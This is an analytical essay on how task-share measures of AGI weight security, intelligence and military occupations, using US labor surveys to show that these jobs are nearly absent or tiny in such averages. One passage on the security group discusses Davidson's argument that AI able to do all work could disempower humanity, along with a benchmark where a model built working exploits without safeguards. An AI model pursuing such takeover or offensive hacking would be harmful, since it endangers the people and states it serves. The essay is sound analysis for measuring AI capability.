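# How task-share measures of AGI weight and cover security, intelligence and military jobs

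## What a task-share measure of AGI is and how it is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work, rather than in one specialty such as chess or translation. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it. Some definitions count AI as general once it can do some large share of the work that people now do for pay. A task-share measure is a figure for that share. People who build these measures usually weight each job by how many people hold it or how much they earn.

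The result is an average, which can be high even when some of its parts are low or missing. AI might therefore reach ninety percent on such a measure before anyone had checked whether it can hack, spy or fight. Whether this can happen depends on how much work the definition covers, which jobs the measure counts, and what evidence the numbers are based on.

### Definitions of AGI by share of work

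In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can perform acceptably. Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, reprinted by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, ranges from dishwasher to geographer. It includes a security guard, but no soldier, detective or intelligence analyst. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's goal of automating "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". They thought human intelligence was too varied for any comprehensive fine-grained measure.

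The best-known definition, in OpenAI's charter, also requires only "most" work. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't list jobs, weight them or set a threshold. On an ordinary reading, any share above half would be enough, so a system could meet the definition without outperforming humans at any security work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

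*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) sets the threshold for AGI at roughly 100% of cognitive tasks. It measures progress towards that threshold as the share of these tasks AI can do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a workflow that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. The measure therefore includes the cognitive parts of a plumber's or soldier's job but excludes the lifting and carrying.

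AI must also be able to do these tasks "readily", which for Davidson means that organisations would profit from making the necessary adjustments and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. This condition is harder to apply to an army than to a bank, because an army doesn't make profits. Davidson also distinguishes AI that can *perform* a share of tasks from AI that can *automate* it, which requires enough computing power to run a copy in place of every human who does the work. An AI that matched a good intelligence analyst could perform the analyst's tasks even if there were only enough chips to run a hundred copies. Davidson concedes that the share would be hard to measure in practice.

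Some milestones cover every task or occupation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 and asked many of them about one of two such milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. It is debatable whether that exemption covers a detective's legal power of arrest.

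The two milestones look almost identical, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One of their guesses is that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If so, even "all work" is ambiguous for jobs that combine desk work with battlefield work.

Other surveys ask about specific shares of tasks. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could do 50, 90 and 99 percent of "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". This measure counts each unique task once, so a task done by a few hundred codebreakers counts as much as one done by millions of cashiers. The median respondent gave even odds of AI reaching 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50.

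The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from that spring, uses a 90 percent threshold differently, applying it to each occupation separately. Under its definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Success in accounting therefore cannot make up for failure in computer security. The definition excludes infantry work because it is mostly physical.

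### The security group and why it matters

The difference between "most" and "all" matters for arguments about power. Davidson thinks that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive output, it could very likely also disempower humanity permanently. One argument for this is that states hold power partly through people who guard networks, gather intelligence, catch criminals and fight. These people do paid work, so AI that can do all paid work can do theirs.

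The inference requires AI to be able to do all tasks. If it can do only 90%, the
 remaining 10% may contain exactly the jobs the argument depends on. The inference also needs some account of physical tasks, because Davidson's 100% covers only cognitive tasks, which include planning a military campaign but not holding a street. Davidson also lists superhuman persuasion and deception among the milestones that the framework cannot predict, though they may well accompany things it can predict.

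The jobs at stake, the security group for short, are these:

- **Computer security:** information security analysts and engineers, digital forensics analysts, and penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission in order to find the weak points.
- **Intelligence:** the officers who collect secret information and the analysts who interpret it.
- **Criminal investigation:** detectives and criminal investigators.
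- **Armed forces:** officers and enlisted personnel, above all those in combat jobs with no civilian counterpart, such as infantry, artillery and special forces.

A task's absence from a task-share measure is not evidence that AI can't do it. OpenAI tests hacking on separate benchmarks. One requires turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored 100 percent on it without its production safeguards.

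### The formula

Most task-share measures rest on the same arithmetic. The frame is the list of people and occupations that the measure counts at all. Each occupation *i* in the frame has a weight *w*, its fraction of the total, and a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well AI does on it. The weights add up to one, and the reading is the sum of weight times score:

$$\text{reading} = \sum_{i \in \text{frame}} w_i \, s_i, \qquad \sum_{i \in \text{frame}} w_i = 1$$

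An occupation's own score is usually an average of the same form, taken over its tasks.

In the United States, the data for these measures come mainly from three government sources. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the official list of occupations, sorted into major groups. Group 55 covers military-specific jobs. O\*NET, a Department of Labor database, describes the tasks, skills and activities in each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited study of language models and jobs, used a version with 19,265 tasks and 1,016 occupations. Most of the weights come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, which reports the number of jobs and the pay in each occupation but leaves out some kinds of workers.

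An invented economy with 200 workers shows how the pieces fit. The weights here are shares of total pay, which comes to $10 million.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 40 | $80,000 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.288 |
| Customer service representatives | 155 | $40,000 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.620 |
| Information security analysts | 5 | $120,000 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
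| **Total** | **200** | | **1.00** | | **0.908** |

The reading is 90.8 percent, although AI can do none of the security analysts' work. If the same AI is measured with occupations weighted by number of workers instead of pay, the analysts' share of the total falls from 6 percent to 2.5 percent and the reading rises to 95.5 percent. If all three occupations count equally, the reading falls to 63 percent.

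Suppose now that nobody has tested AI on the analysts' work, so the people who build the measure leave that occupation out. They scale up the other two weights to total 100 percent, and the pay-weighted reading becomes 96.6 percent. They would get the same figure by assuming that AI does security analysis as well as it does the rest of the economy's work on average. Leaving a job out therefore amounts to a guess about how well AI does it, and in this example the guess is generous. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AI would fail whatever the weights, because one occupation at zero is enough to fail.

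### Four kinds of score

The formula works with any number between 0 and 1, whatever it represents. The definitions of AGI above concern what AI can do, but researchers publish four kinds of scores, and "ninety percent" means something different for each.

**Judged exposure** is an opinion about whether AI could help with a task. Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. On their main scale, a task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. They estimated that a model alone could speed up about 15 percent of US workers' tasks this much, and a model with added software 47 to 56 percent.

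A task that scores 1 still needs a person to do it. If tasks are weighted by hours of work and those making up 90 percent of the hours score 1, the measure comes to 90 percent, but the raters have judged only that AI can save 45 percent of the hours. An intelligence analyst who writes reports twice as fast with AI counts as fully exposed on that task but still has to write the reports.

**Observed use** records what people already do with AI. Researchers at Anthropic started from the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and counted a task only if traffic to the company's Claude models showed enough work-related use of it. They gave full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which a person works with the model. They then averaged task scores into occupations, weighted by the time workers spend on each task, and occupations into broader groups, weighted by employment. For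 computer and mathematical occupations, the group that includes information security analysts, judged exposure was 94 percent and observed use was 33 percent.

A score of 90 percent on this scale would mean that nearly all the work had appeared in Claude's traffic, mostly in automated form. Claude could still be doing much less of it, because a task counts once it passes a threshold, even if most of the people who do it never use AI. A low score, in turn, doesn't show that AI can't do the work. Anthropic's researchers had never seen Claude authorize drug refills, for example, though they agreed that a language model could speed that task up. A feasible task can be missing from the data because of legal limits, because it needs special software or human checks, or because people use another company's model for it.

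The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* of August 2026 combine three sets of exposure scores based on judgment with two based on observed use. To make the five sets comparable, the bureau converted each to percentile ranks. A rank of 0.9 means that an occupation scored higher than 90 percent of occupations. It does not measure how much of the job AI can do.

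**Benchmark performance** comes closest to a test of ability. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations, had professionals compare finished pieces of work without knowing which came from a model. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6 percent of the time. A score of 90 percent would mean that a model did so on nine pieces of work in ten, which is strong evidence about those pieces but weak evidence about anything the benchmark leaves out. Newer results may not be percentages. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports its version of the benchmark in Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads there with 1866, but this rating cannot go into the formula as it stands because it measures the model relative to its rivals.

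**Actual replacement** is the share of work formerly done by people that machines now do without them. A newspaper reader would probably understand "ninety percent" in this sense, and nothing so far comes near that level. Anthropic's researchers found no systematic difference in unemployment since late 2022 between the quarter of US workers whose jobs showed the most observed AI use and workers whose jobs showed none. Their method could have detected a gap of about one percentage point. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in the exposed occupations had dropped by about 14 percent, which was barely statistically significant.

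An occupation can therefore have high exposure and almost no replacement. The bureau warns against treating its categories as estimates of worker replacement. Conversely, a low replacement score is poor evidence that AI lacks the ability to do the work, particularly for the security group, because a government may keep its soldiers and detectives for legal or political reasons long after machines could do their work.

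## Checking who the labor statistics count

A job that is missing from the labor statistics cannot lower an AGI measure's score, however badly AI does it. Security, intelligence and military jobs can go missing in three ways. A survey may leave out a whole population, such as everyone in uniform. It may cover civilian government workers but receive no data from certain agencies. Or it may count people under an occupation code too broad to show what they do.

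The official list of occupations includes soldiers and spies. The Office of Management and Budget's *Standard Occupational Classification Manual* (2018) covers military jobs as well as those in government and private business. It divides them into 23 major groups and 867 detailed occupations, and assigns each worker to one detailed occupation based on the tasks that person performs. Agencies leave some workers out when they use this list to collect data.

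### People in uniform

Most weights come from OEWS, which covers about 830 occupational categories from 22 of the 23 major groups, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*. OEWS leaves out group 55, the military-specific jobs, such as the infantry officers and air crew listed in O\*NET's *Browse by Job Family*.

OEWS excludes the military as an employer, so it leaves out all uniformed service members, not only those in combat jobs. The SOC classes an Army nurse as a nurse because the work is the same, but the OEWS figures for nurses include no Army nurses. Likewise, its figures for mechanics and programmers include nobody serving in the Air Force or Navy. If the survey added group 55, it would count the infantry but still not these nurses, mechanics and programmers.

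Most service members work outside combat specialties. In February 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 1.29 million people were on active duty, including the Coast Guard, and only about 187,000 of them, or one in seven, were in combat specialties. Slightly more enlisted people were vehicle and machinery mechanics (about 149,600) than combat specialists (about 147,900). Another 172,000 enlisted people were in engineering, science and technical jobs, a category that includes the military's intelligence and information technology specialists. The one-in-seven figure is only a rough guide to the size of group 55, because the military categorizes jobs differently and places some air crew under transportation.

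Leaving out many of these people does little harm to the measure. If AI can do a civilian mechanic's work, it can probably do most of an Air Force mechanic's work too, so omitting Air Force mechanics only gives mechanics slightly too little weight. The omission matters more for service members who break into foreign computer networks, because the closest civilian job, penetration tester, is also hard to find in the data.

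Other US surveys treat the military differently, but none simply counts soldiers as employed people:

- **The Current Population Survey** is the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. As the bureau explains in *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, it covers civilians and excludes people on active duty. It doesn't treat weekend or summer training in the National Guard or Reserve as employment either, so a bank teller who trains with the Guard counts as a bank teller. About 755,000 people were in the Guard and the main reserve forces in February 2024.
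- **The payroll survey**, officially the Current Employment Statistics, asks employers how many people they pay each month. It covers only civilians. It also sorts jobs by industry, so it cannot supply a weight for each occupation.
- **The American Community Survey**, which the Census Bureau runs every year, does reach people in uniform. But under the Census Bureau's definitions, as Donnelly (2020), in *Research and the Census*, explains, they are in the labor force but neither employed nor unemployed. A researcher who keeps only the "employed" people in the data drops every soldier, perhaps without noticing.
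- **The National Employment Matrix** is the table of jobs by industry and occupation that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its employment projections. The bureau's *Employment Projections Data Overview* names OEWS, the payroll survey and the Current Population Survey as its main sources. All three omit active-duty personnel, so combining them does not fill the gap.

The matrix adds self-employed people, such as freelance penetration testers, whom OEWS excludes. It takes its data on them from the Current Population Survey.

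### Intelligence agencies

The stated scope of OEWS includes the civilian executive branch, which would include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), but it can count only the federal employees it has records for. Most of those records come from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency.

OPM doesn't have records for everyone. The Office of Personnel Management's *Data Sources*, which describes the data released in May 2026, lists the parts of the executive branch that are missing. Five of them are central to intelligence work:

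- the CIA
- the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes
- the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA)
- the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the others.

The State Department's Foreign Service is missing too.

The five intelligence agencies are missing from OPM's data, and OEWS almost certainly has no other source for them. The Postal Service and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, are also missing, but OEWS gets their records separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes no such arrangement for the intelligence agencies.

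The bureau's wider count of jobs doesn't fill the gap either. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages draws on unemployment insurance records and covers more than 95 percent of US jobs. OEWS adjusts its employment totals to match this count. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *QCEW Overview*, the count leaves out the armed forces and, for security reasons, "certain national security agencies," which the overview doesn't name.

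The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook for its payroll survey, *Current Employment Statistics*, names four intelligence agencies whose employees the survey excludes: the CIA, the NSA, the DIA and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which became the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2003. The old name suggests that the list predates the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which opened in 2005, so the office's absence from the list is weak evidence that the survey covers it.

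OEWS probably counts Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents, because it receives a full annual census of the executive branch from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). A 2015 Census Bureau document about federal job data obtained from OPM lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Secret Service among the missing agencies, but none of the three is on OPM's current list of exclusions. They may have been missing because OPM holds records that it does not share. Under its *Data Release Policy* (2020), OPM treats all three agencies as sensitive and generally withholds records about their individual employees.

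It also counts most civilians who work for the military. OPM's data covered about 2.3 million federal employees in September 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. More than 700,000 of them worked for the Defense Department. The count therefore includes a civilian programmer on an Army base but excludes a uniformed programmer in the same office.

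The US government doesn't publish the number of people who work for its intelligence agencies. Budget documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 put the total at about 107,000. That figure is old, but the missing intelligence staff are probably still far fewer than the missing military personnel.

Household surveys are more likely to reach intelligence staff because they collect answers from people at home instead of relying on an agency's records. The American Community Survey relies on people to report that they work for the federal government, so an NSA mathematician who answers frankly can appear in it as a mathematician employed by the government. A CIA officer working under cover might not answer accurately.

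The five sources compare as follows:

| Source | Counts people in uniform? | Counts CIA and NSA staff? | Counts freelancers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEWS | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| Payroll survey | No | No | No |
| Current Population Survey | Not if on active duty | Possibly | Yes |
| American Community Survey | Yes, but not as "employed" | Possibly | Yes |
| National Employment Matrix | No | Almost certainly not | Yes |

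### Contractors with security clearances

Private companies do some of the government's secret work, and their employees need security clearances to do it. OEWS has no general exclusion for these employees. It samples private companies from unemployment insurance records and surveys them about their workers' occupations. OEWS can therefore count a contractor's analyst who works inside the NSA, but not the NSA's own employees.

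Analysts who work for contractors are still hard to identify in the OEWS data, which sort workers by occupation, industry and place but don't show who has a clearance or which agency a company works for. A programmer who builds hacking tools for the NSA may therefore look the same as one who builds payroll software for a hospital.

About a third of the eligible establishments in the May 2025 sample did not respond to the survey, which adds further uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the mix of jobs at each of these from similar establishments that did respond, usually ten, matched by industry, size, location and whether they are public or private. An intelligence contractor that doesn't respond might therefore be counted as having the job mix of ordinary computer consultancies. The total number of jobs would be about right, but the estimate could miss the work that makes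 the contractor unusual.

### Jobs inside broader codes

Even when OEWS counts people in the security group, its figures may not show what work those people do. O\*NET often divides an SOC occupation into several more specific ones, adding a decimal point and two digits to the SOC code. OEWS doesn't publish job counts or pay at that level, so a researcher can find a description of a specialized job in O\*NET but no weight for it in OEWS.

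Intelligence analysts, for example, have no separate pay figure. Their O\*NET code, 33-3021.06, puts them in SOC occupation 33-3021, detectives and criminal investigators. The median of $93,790 a year in O\*NET's *National Wages 33-3021.06* is the 2025 figure for that whole occupation. OEWS wages also leave out overtime, so a measure that weights jobs by OEWS pay underweights detectives if they work more overtime than other workers.

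O\*NET's *Intelligence Analysts* occupation covers people who use intelligence to anticipate and prevent organized crime, including terrorism. Its sample job titles include crime analyst, criminal intelligence specialist and police crime and intelligence analyst. The labor statistics also leave out CIA and DIA staff, so a good score on this occupation would mostly be evidence that AI can do police intelligence work, and less that it can judge a foreign government's intentions.

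Computer security jobs are split between two occupation codes. Information security analysts, who protect an organization's networks, have their own code, 15-1212, so a researcher can look up how many there are and what they earn. Penetration testers share the code 15-1299 with other occupations, including information security engineers, digital forensics analysts and blockchain engineers. O\*NET's *Occupational Listings* gives penetration testers the more detailed code 15-1299.04, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics labels 15-1299 "Computer occupations, all other" in its employment matrix.

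The people whose job is to attack computer systems are therefore in a leftover category, which can have a high average score even if AI can do none of their work. Suppose that penetration testers make up a tenth of the category, and that AI can do none of their work but all of everyone else's. The category would score 0.9, or 0.99 if they made up only a hundredth. OEWS publishes only the total for the category, so we can't use it to tell which share is closer to the truth. Some researchers might give each O\*NET occupation within a code equal weight, but that is a guess about how many people do each job.

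A government committee is reviewing the SOC codes, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the review and any revision to be complete by the beginning of 2027, for use in data from 2028. If the new version gives penetration testers or intelligence analysts a separate code, OEWS could start publishing their numbers and pay. It would still omit soldiers and CIA staff, who are left out for reasons unrelated to the codes.

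### Counting the military in GDP and abroad

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, includes the work of soldiers. National defense isn't sold on a market, so statisticians value it largely by what it costs to provide, including military pay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the US figures, bases its wage estimates on the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, but that census leaves out the armed forces, so the bureau needs another source for military pay.

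A measure can therefore define "economically valuable work" as work that contributes to GDP, which includes an infantry officer's work, yet give that work zero weight because its weights come from OEWS. Such a measure covers only most of the civilian economy, even if it claims to cover the whole economy.

The omission is easier to see in the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which many countries use and which puts the armed forces in their own major group, numbered 0. This group includes "all jobs held by members of the armed forces", including conscripts, according to the text reproduced on the careers site TUCareers. ISCO therefore puts an army nurse in group 0, while the SOC classifies the same person as a nurse.

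ISCO puts all military personnel in uniform in one group, so a researcher can immediately see whether a measure includes them. But it divides that group by rank, so it cannot separate a sergeant who repairs trucks from one who breaks codes. The SOC can separate them by their work, but only if a survey counts them, and OEWS counts neither.

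## Calculating how much these jobs weigh

The security jobs that appear in the labor statistics make up a tiny part of the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which contains the OEWS results for May 2025, lists 155,495,730 US jobs with mean pay of $69,770 a year. Multiplying the two gives a national wage bill of about $10.85 trillion. An occupation's pay weight is its wage bill divided by that figure.

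The survey counted 190,650 information security analysts, who earned $132,510 on average and about $25.3 billion in total. They held 0.12 percent of jobs and earned 0.23 percent of pay.

### The group's share of jobs and pay

The weight of the whole group depends on which occupations it includes. A narrow version contains security analysts plus detectives and criminal investigators, whose code also covers intelligence analysts. A broad version adds police officers, private detectives, security guards and "computer occupations, all other", which includes penetration testers. The broad version deliberately overcounts, since it includes patrol officers and night watchmen, who are not part of the security group, and many computer workers whose jobs have nothing to do with security.

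| Occupation | Jobs | Mean pay | Share of jobs | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Detectives and criminal investigators | 114,430 | $99,430 | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| **Narrow total** | **305,080** | | **0.20%** | **0.34%** |
| Computer occupations, all other | 435,370 | $122,230 | 0.28% | 0.49% |
| Police officers | 674,910 | $79,280 | 0.43% | 0.49% |
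| Private detectives and investigators | 35,580 | $60,150 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Security guards | 1,283,470 | $42,470 | 0.83% | 0.50% |
| **Broad total** | **2,734,410** | | **1.76%** | **1.84%** |

Even the broad group earns less than 2 percent of all pay. Adding supervisors of police and detectives would bring its share to 2.0 percent. Without the police, private detectives and guards, the group's share falls to 0.83 percent, which is roughly the most that the civilian part of the security group could weigh in these data.

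For comparison, general and operations managers, a single occupation, earn 4.4 percent of all pay, and software developers earn 2.3 percent. A small error in AI's score on managers could change the overall result more than AI's entire score on security analysts.

These calculations need mean pay. The bureau also publishes medians, but multiplying a median by the number of jobs doesn't give total pay, because a median doesn't reflect how much high earners make. Using medians for both the analysts and the whole workforce would put the analysts at 0.31 percent of pay, a third too high.

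Job growth will not raise the weight of information security analysts much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* projects that the number of these jobs will grow 21 percent by 2035, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. If the analysts' relative pay stays the same, their weight would rise from 0.23 to about 0.27 percent.

### Four ways to weight

Weighting by employment counts every job equally. It suits questions about how many people AI might affect, and it needs no judgement about whose work is worth more. But OEWS counts part-time jobs the same as full-time ones. The method also gives security guards as a group nearly seven times the weight of security analysts.

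Weighting by pay is closer to what "economically valuable work" suggests. It narrows the gap between guards and analysts to about two to one. It also expresses the result in money, as the share of the national wage bill that AI's abilities cover.

The reader still has to check which wages a percentage is measured against. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) looks at tasks that computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, could technically do. If one system served the whole economy, at least partial automation would make economic sense for tasks that account for 99.6 percent of the pay attached to all the tasks it could do. That pay is a small share of all pay in the economy.

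Weighting all occupations equally stops large ones from outweighing small ones, which makes it attractive as a test of breadth. With about 830 occupations in OEWS, each would get 0.12 percent. Security analysts would weigh almost exactly what they do under employment weights, because their occupation is about average in size. The narrow group would weigh 0.24 percent and the broad group 0.84 percent, the latter because OEWS splits that group's police officers into two occupations.

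Equal weights are a problem because they depend on how finely statisticians have divided the workforce. OEWS splits college teachers by subject into more than 30 occupations, so college teachers would outweigh the broad group by more than five to one. The country's 3,330 geography professors would count as much as all its security analysts. Penetration testers would share a single weight with all the other jobs in their leftover category. Counting each unique task once, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did in their survey, has the same problem at the level of tasks.

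Value added is the hardest of the four to apply. FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026) defines it as an industry's contribution to GDP, made up of employees' compensation, taxes on production minus subsidies, and the operating surplus. (FRED is the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.) Its advantage is that the weights match each industry's size in the economy, including the part that goes to owners instead of workers. But value added is calculated for industries rather than occupations, so a researcher needs a rule for dividing it among the people who work in each industry.

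*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses one such rule. It weights each of nine sectors by its share of GDP, then divides that weight among the sector's evaluated occupations by employment. Pay does not affect the weights, so a security analyst at a bank would count as much as a teller. Whether that analyst would count more or less than one at a software company depends on the sizes of the two sectors.

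Value added in defense is measured mostly by what the government spends. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2019), the estimates also use a zero rate of return on government assets. GDP therefore includes a warship's depreciation but not the value of preventing the wars it may deter.

The resulting figure is still larger than the military's payroll. Military compensation averaged about $215 billion over 2025, according to FRED's *National defense consumption expenditures* (2026), and civilian defense employees received another $134 billion in FRED's data. Depreciation of defense assets was $221 billion, according to FRED's *Federal government consumption expenditures* (2026). Together these come to about $570 billion, a little under 2 percent of a US GDP of roughly $31 trillion. Nearly two fifths of that total is depreciation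 rather than pay for work.

### Adding people in uniform

OEWS leaves out uniformed military personnel, so they have zero weight in a measure built on it. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the survey did count them.

The *Defense Manpower Profile Report* (2026) from the Department of War (the Defense Department's second name since September 2025) estimates that 1,283,309 people were on active duty in fiscal year 2025, not counting the Coast Guard. They make up 0.82 percent of jobs once added to both the group and the national total. Including the 766,000 members of the Guard and the main reserve forces would raise that to 1.30 percent, but many of them already appear in OEWS under a civilian job.

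Soldiers' pay is harder to measure because much of it comes as allowances. Sergeants at pay grade E-5 average $49,965 a year in basic pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Adding housing and food allowances, and the tax saved because those allowances are exempt, brings the total to $89,148. Civilian workers pay for housing and food out of their wages, so comparing those wages with the higher total is fairer.

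The Department of War's *Military Personnel Programs (M-1)* (2026) reports $72.4 billion of basic pay for the active forces in fiscal year 2025. Housing allowances added $27.0 billion and food allowances $5.3 billion, for a total of $104.7 billion, or about $82,000 a person. This is somewhat low because it omits the allowances' tax advantage and the value of barracks housing. The whole military personnel budget, $185.5 billion, is a generous upper limit because it includes reserve pay, moving costs and payments towards pensions and retirees' health care, while the OEWS figures for all other workers exclude benefits.

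| How the military enters | Military alone | Narrow group plus military | Broad group plus military |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of active-duty personnel | 0.82% | 1.01% | 2.56% |
| By basic pay | 0.66% | 1.00% | 2.49% |
| By basic pay, housing and food | 0.96% | 1.29% | 2.78% |
| By the whole personnel budget | 1.68% | 2.01% | 3.49% |

The military would have the most weight in the security group by any of these calculations. But if the one in seven service members in combat specialties earn average military pay, they would account for only about 0.14 percent of all pay.

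Intelligence staff would add little. If the 107,000 people in the leaked 2013 budget documents all earned as much as the average security analyst, their pay would be about $14 billion, which would raise the largest figure in the table from 3.49 percent to 3.62 percent. Even this total, the broadest here, is smaller than the weight of general and operations managers.

A larger military would not change this either. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the administration has asked for 1,342,900 active-duty personnel in fiscal year 2027. That would bring the military to 0.86 percent of jobs.

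### The most that a reading can prove

These weights put a limit on what a high reading can tell anyone about the security group. Call the group's weight *d*, AI's average score on the group *a*, and its average score on everything else *b*. The reading *r* is then

$$r = d\,a + (1-d)\,b$$

If AI scores zero on the group and 100 percent on everything else, the reading is 1 − *d*. With jobs weighted by pay, that is 99.77 percent for security analysts.

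Rearranging the formula shows what a given reading guarantees:

$$a = \frac{r - (1-d)\,b}{d}$$

A higher score elsewhere leaves less for the group to have contributed. The lowest possible value of *a* therefore comes from setting *b* to 1, its maximum. Since a score can't be negative, the guarantee is

$$a_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-r}{d}\right)$$

The fraction compares the reading's shortfall from 100 percent with the group's weight. If the shortfall is at least as large as the weight, an AI could fail at every task in the group and still get that reading. At a reading of 90 percent the shortfall is 10 percent, so the group would have to weigh more than 10 percent before the reading guaranteed any ability at its tasks. To weigh that much, the group would have to earn more than $1.08 trillion a year, over five times what the broad group earns now.

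The guarantee stays weak until the reading is very close to 100 percent:

| Group, weighted by pay | Weight | Reading must exceed | Guaranteed score at 99% | Guaranteed score at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | 0.23% | 99.77% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Narrow group | 0.34% | 99.66% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Broad group | 1.84% | 98.16% | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Broad group plus military (pay, housing and food) | 2.78% | 97.22% | 0.64 | 0.96 |
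| Widest total, with intelligence staff | 3.62% | 96.38% | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The lower rows give stronger guarantees, but only about averages over large, mixed groups. At a reading of 99 percent, AI must average at least 0.46 on the broad group. It could reach that average by doing most of the work of guards and police officers while scoring zero on security analysts, detectives, private detectives and the leftover computer category, which together earn only 0.85 percent of pay.

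A measure that rounds to whole percentages would show 99.5 percent as 100, so AI could score zero on the entire narrow group and still be reported at 100 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the duties within an occupation. The bureau lists eight typical duties for security analysts, including checking networks for vulnerabilities. If the eight duties split the occupation's pay weight equally, checking networks would account for 0.03 percent of the total. A reading would have to exceed 99.97 percent to guarantee that AI could do any of that duty.

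An AI could fail completely on these jobs and still score 90 percent overall. It could score zero on security analysts' work and 90.2 percent on everything else, or zero on the whole broad group and 91.7 percent on everything else. Someone who sees only the total cannot distinguish either case from an AI that scores 90 percent on every occupation.

Even a reading of 100 percent doesn't guarantee that AI can do the jobs a measure leaves out, such as soldiers' jobs in a measure that uses OEWS weights.

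All of this describes the worst case, in which an AI does everything else well but scores zero on security work. Knowing whether that would really happen requires evidence about how abilities correlate, which the weights don't provide.

### Small pay and small importance

One could reply that the group's tiny weight is correct. If society spends 0.23 percent of its wage bill on security analysts, perhaps their work is about 0.23 percent of what matters.

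Economists have a serious argument for weighting jobs by pay. In a competitive labor market, an employer keeps hiring until one more worker adds about as much to output as that worker costs. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) explicitly assumes that wages depend only on what the last worker adds. Under that assumption, pay measures the value of slightly more or less of each kind of work, in the same unit for every job.

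*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) builds on this with a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how improvements in one part of an economy add up. In this version, AI's effect on GDP is roughly the fraction of tasks it affects, weighted by their economic size, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The explanatory page *AI Economics* (2026) expresses this fraction as a share of the wage bill, then also multiplies by labor's share of national income and by the fraction of the tasks that AI can do cost-effectively.

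If AI cut the cost of security analysts' work by 30 percent, it would save 0.07 percent of the national wage bill. The same cut for general and operations managers would save 1.3 percent. This difference matters when estimating how much richer AI will make the country, and giving analysts a weight of 10 percent because security is important would make the estimate wrong.

However, the argument works for small changes, not for losing an ability altogether. A bank hires security analysts until one more would prevent losses about equal to their salary. The first few it hired may be preventing far more, since without them anyone might be able to empty its accounts. The bank's payroll shows what the last analyst is worth, but it shows much less about what the bank would lose if it had no analysts, or if an attacker had abilities that its analysts couldn't match.

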